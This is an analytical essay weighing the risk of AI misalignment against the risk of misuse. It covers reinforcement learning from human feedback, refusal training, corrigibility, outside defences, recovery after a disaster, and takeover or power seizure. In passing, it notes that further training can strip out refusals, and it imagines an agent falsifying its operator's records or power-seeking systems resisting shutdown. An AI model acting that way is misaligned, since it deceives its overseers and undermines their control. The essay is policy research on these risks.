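A model that reliably follows instructions is safer when its users mean well, but it is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this tradeoff for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. Such an AI might take over if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned with the people who control it, they might use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a similar but less severe tradeoff may apply to today's systems.

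Their argument rests on how particular methods work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait such as honesty. Both methods give finer control over a model, and anyone with enough access can use that control for a different purpose. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training can remove the refusals.

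A system that does little on its own initiative is less likely to pursue unwanted goals, but it is also less able to resist a malicious user. Safety researchers often want a system to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it and change its goals, but an attacker who gained control of the system could change its goals too.

Suppose that, in the illustrative model, a new method halves the rate of harmful behaviour but makes AI 50% more useful to attackers. Expected catastrophes from misalignment fall from 0.01 to 0.005 a year, while those from misuse rise from 0.02 to 0.03, so the total rises from 0.03 to 0.035. If misalignment had started at 0.04, it would have fallen to 0.02, and the total would have fallen from 0.06 to 0.05. So whether the method is worth using depends on which risk was larger to begin with.

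Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the tradeoff is inevitable. A system aligned with the interests of everyone it could affect would have no outsiders to harm, although people might later retrain it. They also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where its goals change as theirs do. Dynamic alignment makes long malicious plans easier because the system keeps following the attacker. Static alignment makes them harder, but the system may become misaligned when people's goals change and its own do not.

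The tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse looks weaker for disasters that are side effects of ordinary work. Terrorists gain almost nothing if an agent running a power grid learns that cutting power to a hospital is worse than overloading a line, but they gain much more if it learns to obey any operator more precisely. Training that targets a particular harmful tendency should therefore carry less misuse risk than training for general obedience.

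Rules for companies are less likely to involve a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that outside risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less intense competition would reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights is an exception. It helps independent safety researchers and keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few companies, but it also gives attackers a model they can retrain.

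### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against both misuse and misalignment belong outside AI models. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because the attacker keeps the rest of the plan elsewhere. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the theft whoever wrote the message. Similarly, securing a power company's network protects it from both criminals and misaligned agents.

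The AI Futures Project agrees that such defences are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against far more capable systems. It compares those systems to a foreign intelligence service, which ordinary security measures would not stop. Intelligence agencies that face such opponents also try to make sure their own staff are loyal. The group thinks AI developers similarly need to build systems that are not motivated to attack people.

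An AI system that no outside defence can stop could probably take over, so the first half of this reply has little bearing on lesser catastrophes. The comparison with disloyal staff is more relevant, because network security does not stop an agent that already controls the network. Giving each system only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege, does help. Without it, stronger outside defences would reduce misuse more than misalignment, and misalignment would rise in the ranking even if its probability stayed the same.

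Outside defences also take time to build. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), AI now finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. After Anthropic reported flaws to software maintainers, several asked the company to slow down, and only 75 flaws had been fixed as of a 22 May update. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have done too little and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk.

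Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes making better use of what she calls "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in the leading models and spreading to many more users. Barak likewise treats models' refusals to answer questions about biological weapons as a way to gain time. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the buffer is only a few months, it is long enough to fix a web browser but much too short to replace a national grid's control systems.

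### Recovery and correction after a disaster

A misuse disaster and a misalignment disaster with the same death toll can leave very different dangers behind. The attacker in a misuse disaster may still be free and have the model, and others may copy the method. If a misaligned system caused the deaths, its operator can switch it off, and the developer can withdraw other copies it controls. But if thousands of hospitals relied on the same faulty agent, removing it overnight might kill some of their patients.

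A disaster acts as a warning shot only if people experience it as a sudden event, find it surprising, and connect it with AI. They must also change how they build or use AI in response, while doing so can still help.

If somebody used AI to create a pandemic, people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists have not settled the origin of Covid-19, and a virus may carry no sign that a model helped design it. The company hosting the model might have deleted the conversations, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use a downloaded model. Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, governments might focus mostly on vaccines and DNA screening, and use more AI for both.

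The most noticeable cyberattacks are not always the most sophisticated. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and never reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, and the resulting fuel shortages and panic buying led the White House to get involved. If the attackers had used AI in either case, much of the anger would still have been directed at them, and the obvious remedy would have been better cyberdefence.

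In a misalignment disaster, there is no criminal or enemy state to blame, so it seems more likely than equally harmful misuse to change how people build AI. Investigators would also have the operator's records, unless the agent had falsified them. But a blackout caused by a badly trained agent might look like an ordinary software failure, and the company might fix only that fault. No misalignment disaster on this scale has happened, so this is a guess about how people would react.

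A disaster of either kind could also leave society less able to deal with the next one. A severe pandemic could occupy governments for years while AI development continued at nearly its usual speed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how repeated disruptions by AI could weaken one institution after another, until a further failure spreads through all of them and society never recovers.

### If only lasting loss counts

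Raising the threshold to permanent loss tends to increase misalignment's share of the risk, because the comparison then includes takeover again. In the illustrative model, misuse causes 0.02 catastrophes a year and misalignment causes 0.01. If 5% of the misuse catastrophes and 40% of the misalignment ones end in permanent loss, misuse causes 0.001 such catastrophes a year and misalignment causes 0.004, four times as many.

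Carlsmith's 40% applies to power-seeking systems, and it would be far too high for an agent that causes a blackout as a side effect and then doesn't resist being switched off. If only 1% of misalignment catastrophes ended in permanent loss, misuse would outweigh misalignment by ten to one. Ranking the two by lasting loss therefore requires separate estimates for power-seeking and ordinary failures.

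Lesser disasters also affect lasting loss indirectly, by changing what happens later:

indirect effect = chance of the disaster × change in the later chance of permanent loss

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a misuse disaster that weakens governments and raises the later chance of permanent loss from 5% to 7%. This adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a misalignment disaster that leads to better rules and lowers the later chance from 5% to 3%. This subtracts 0.1 percentage points. The signs could easily be reversed if the misuse disaster led to strong defences or the misalignment disaster led only to a software update.

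Misuse could also directly and permanently deprive nearly everyone of the ability to shape the future, if a small group used obedient and very capable AI to seize power and keep it. People would still be in charge, but only a few of them. Barak counts this among the main ways the arrival of advanced AI could go badly. The risk also complicates efforts to prevent terrorism. Keeping the best models away from the public makes it harder for a terrorist to use one to kill thousands of people, but it also leaves those models with the few companies and governments best placed to seize power.
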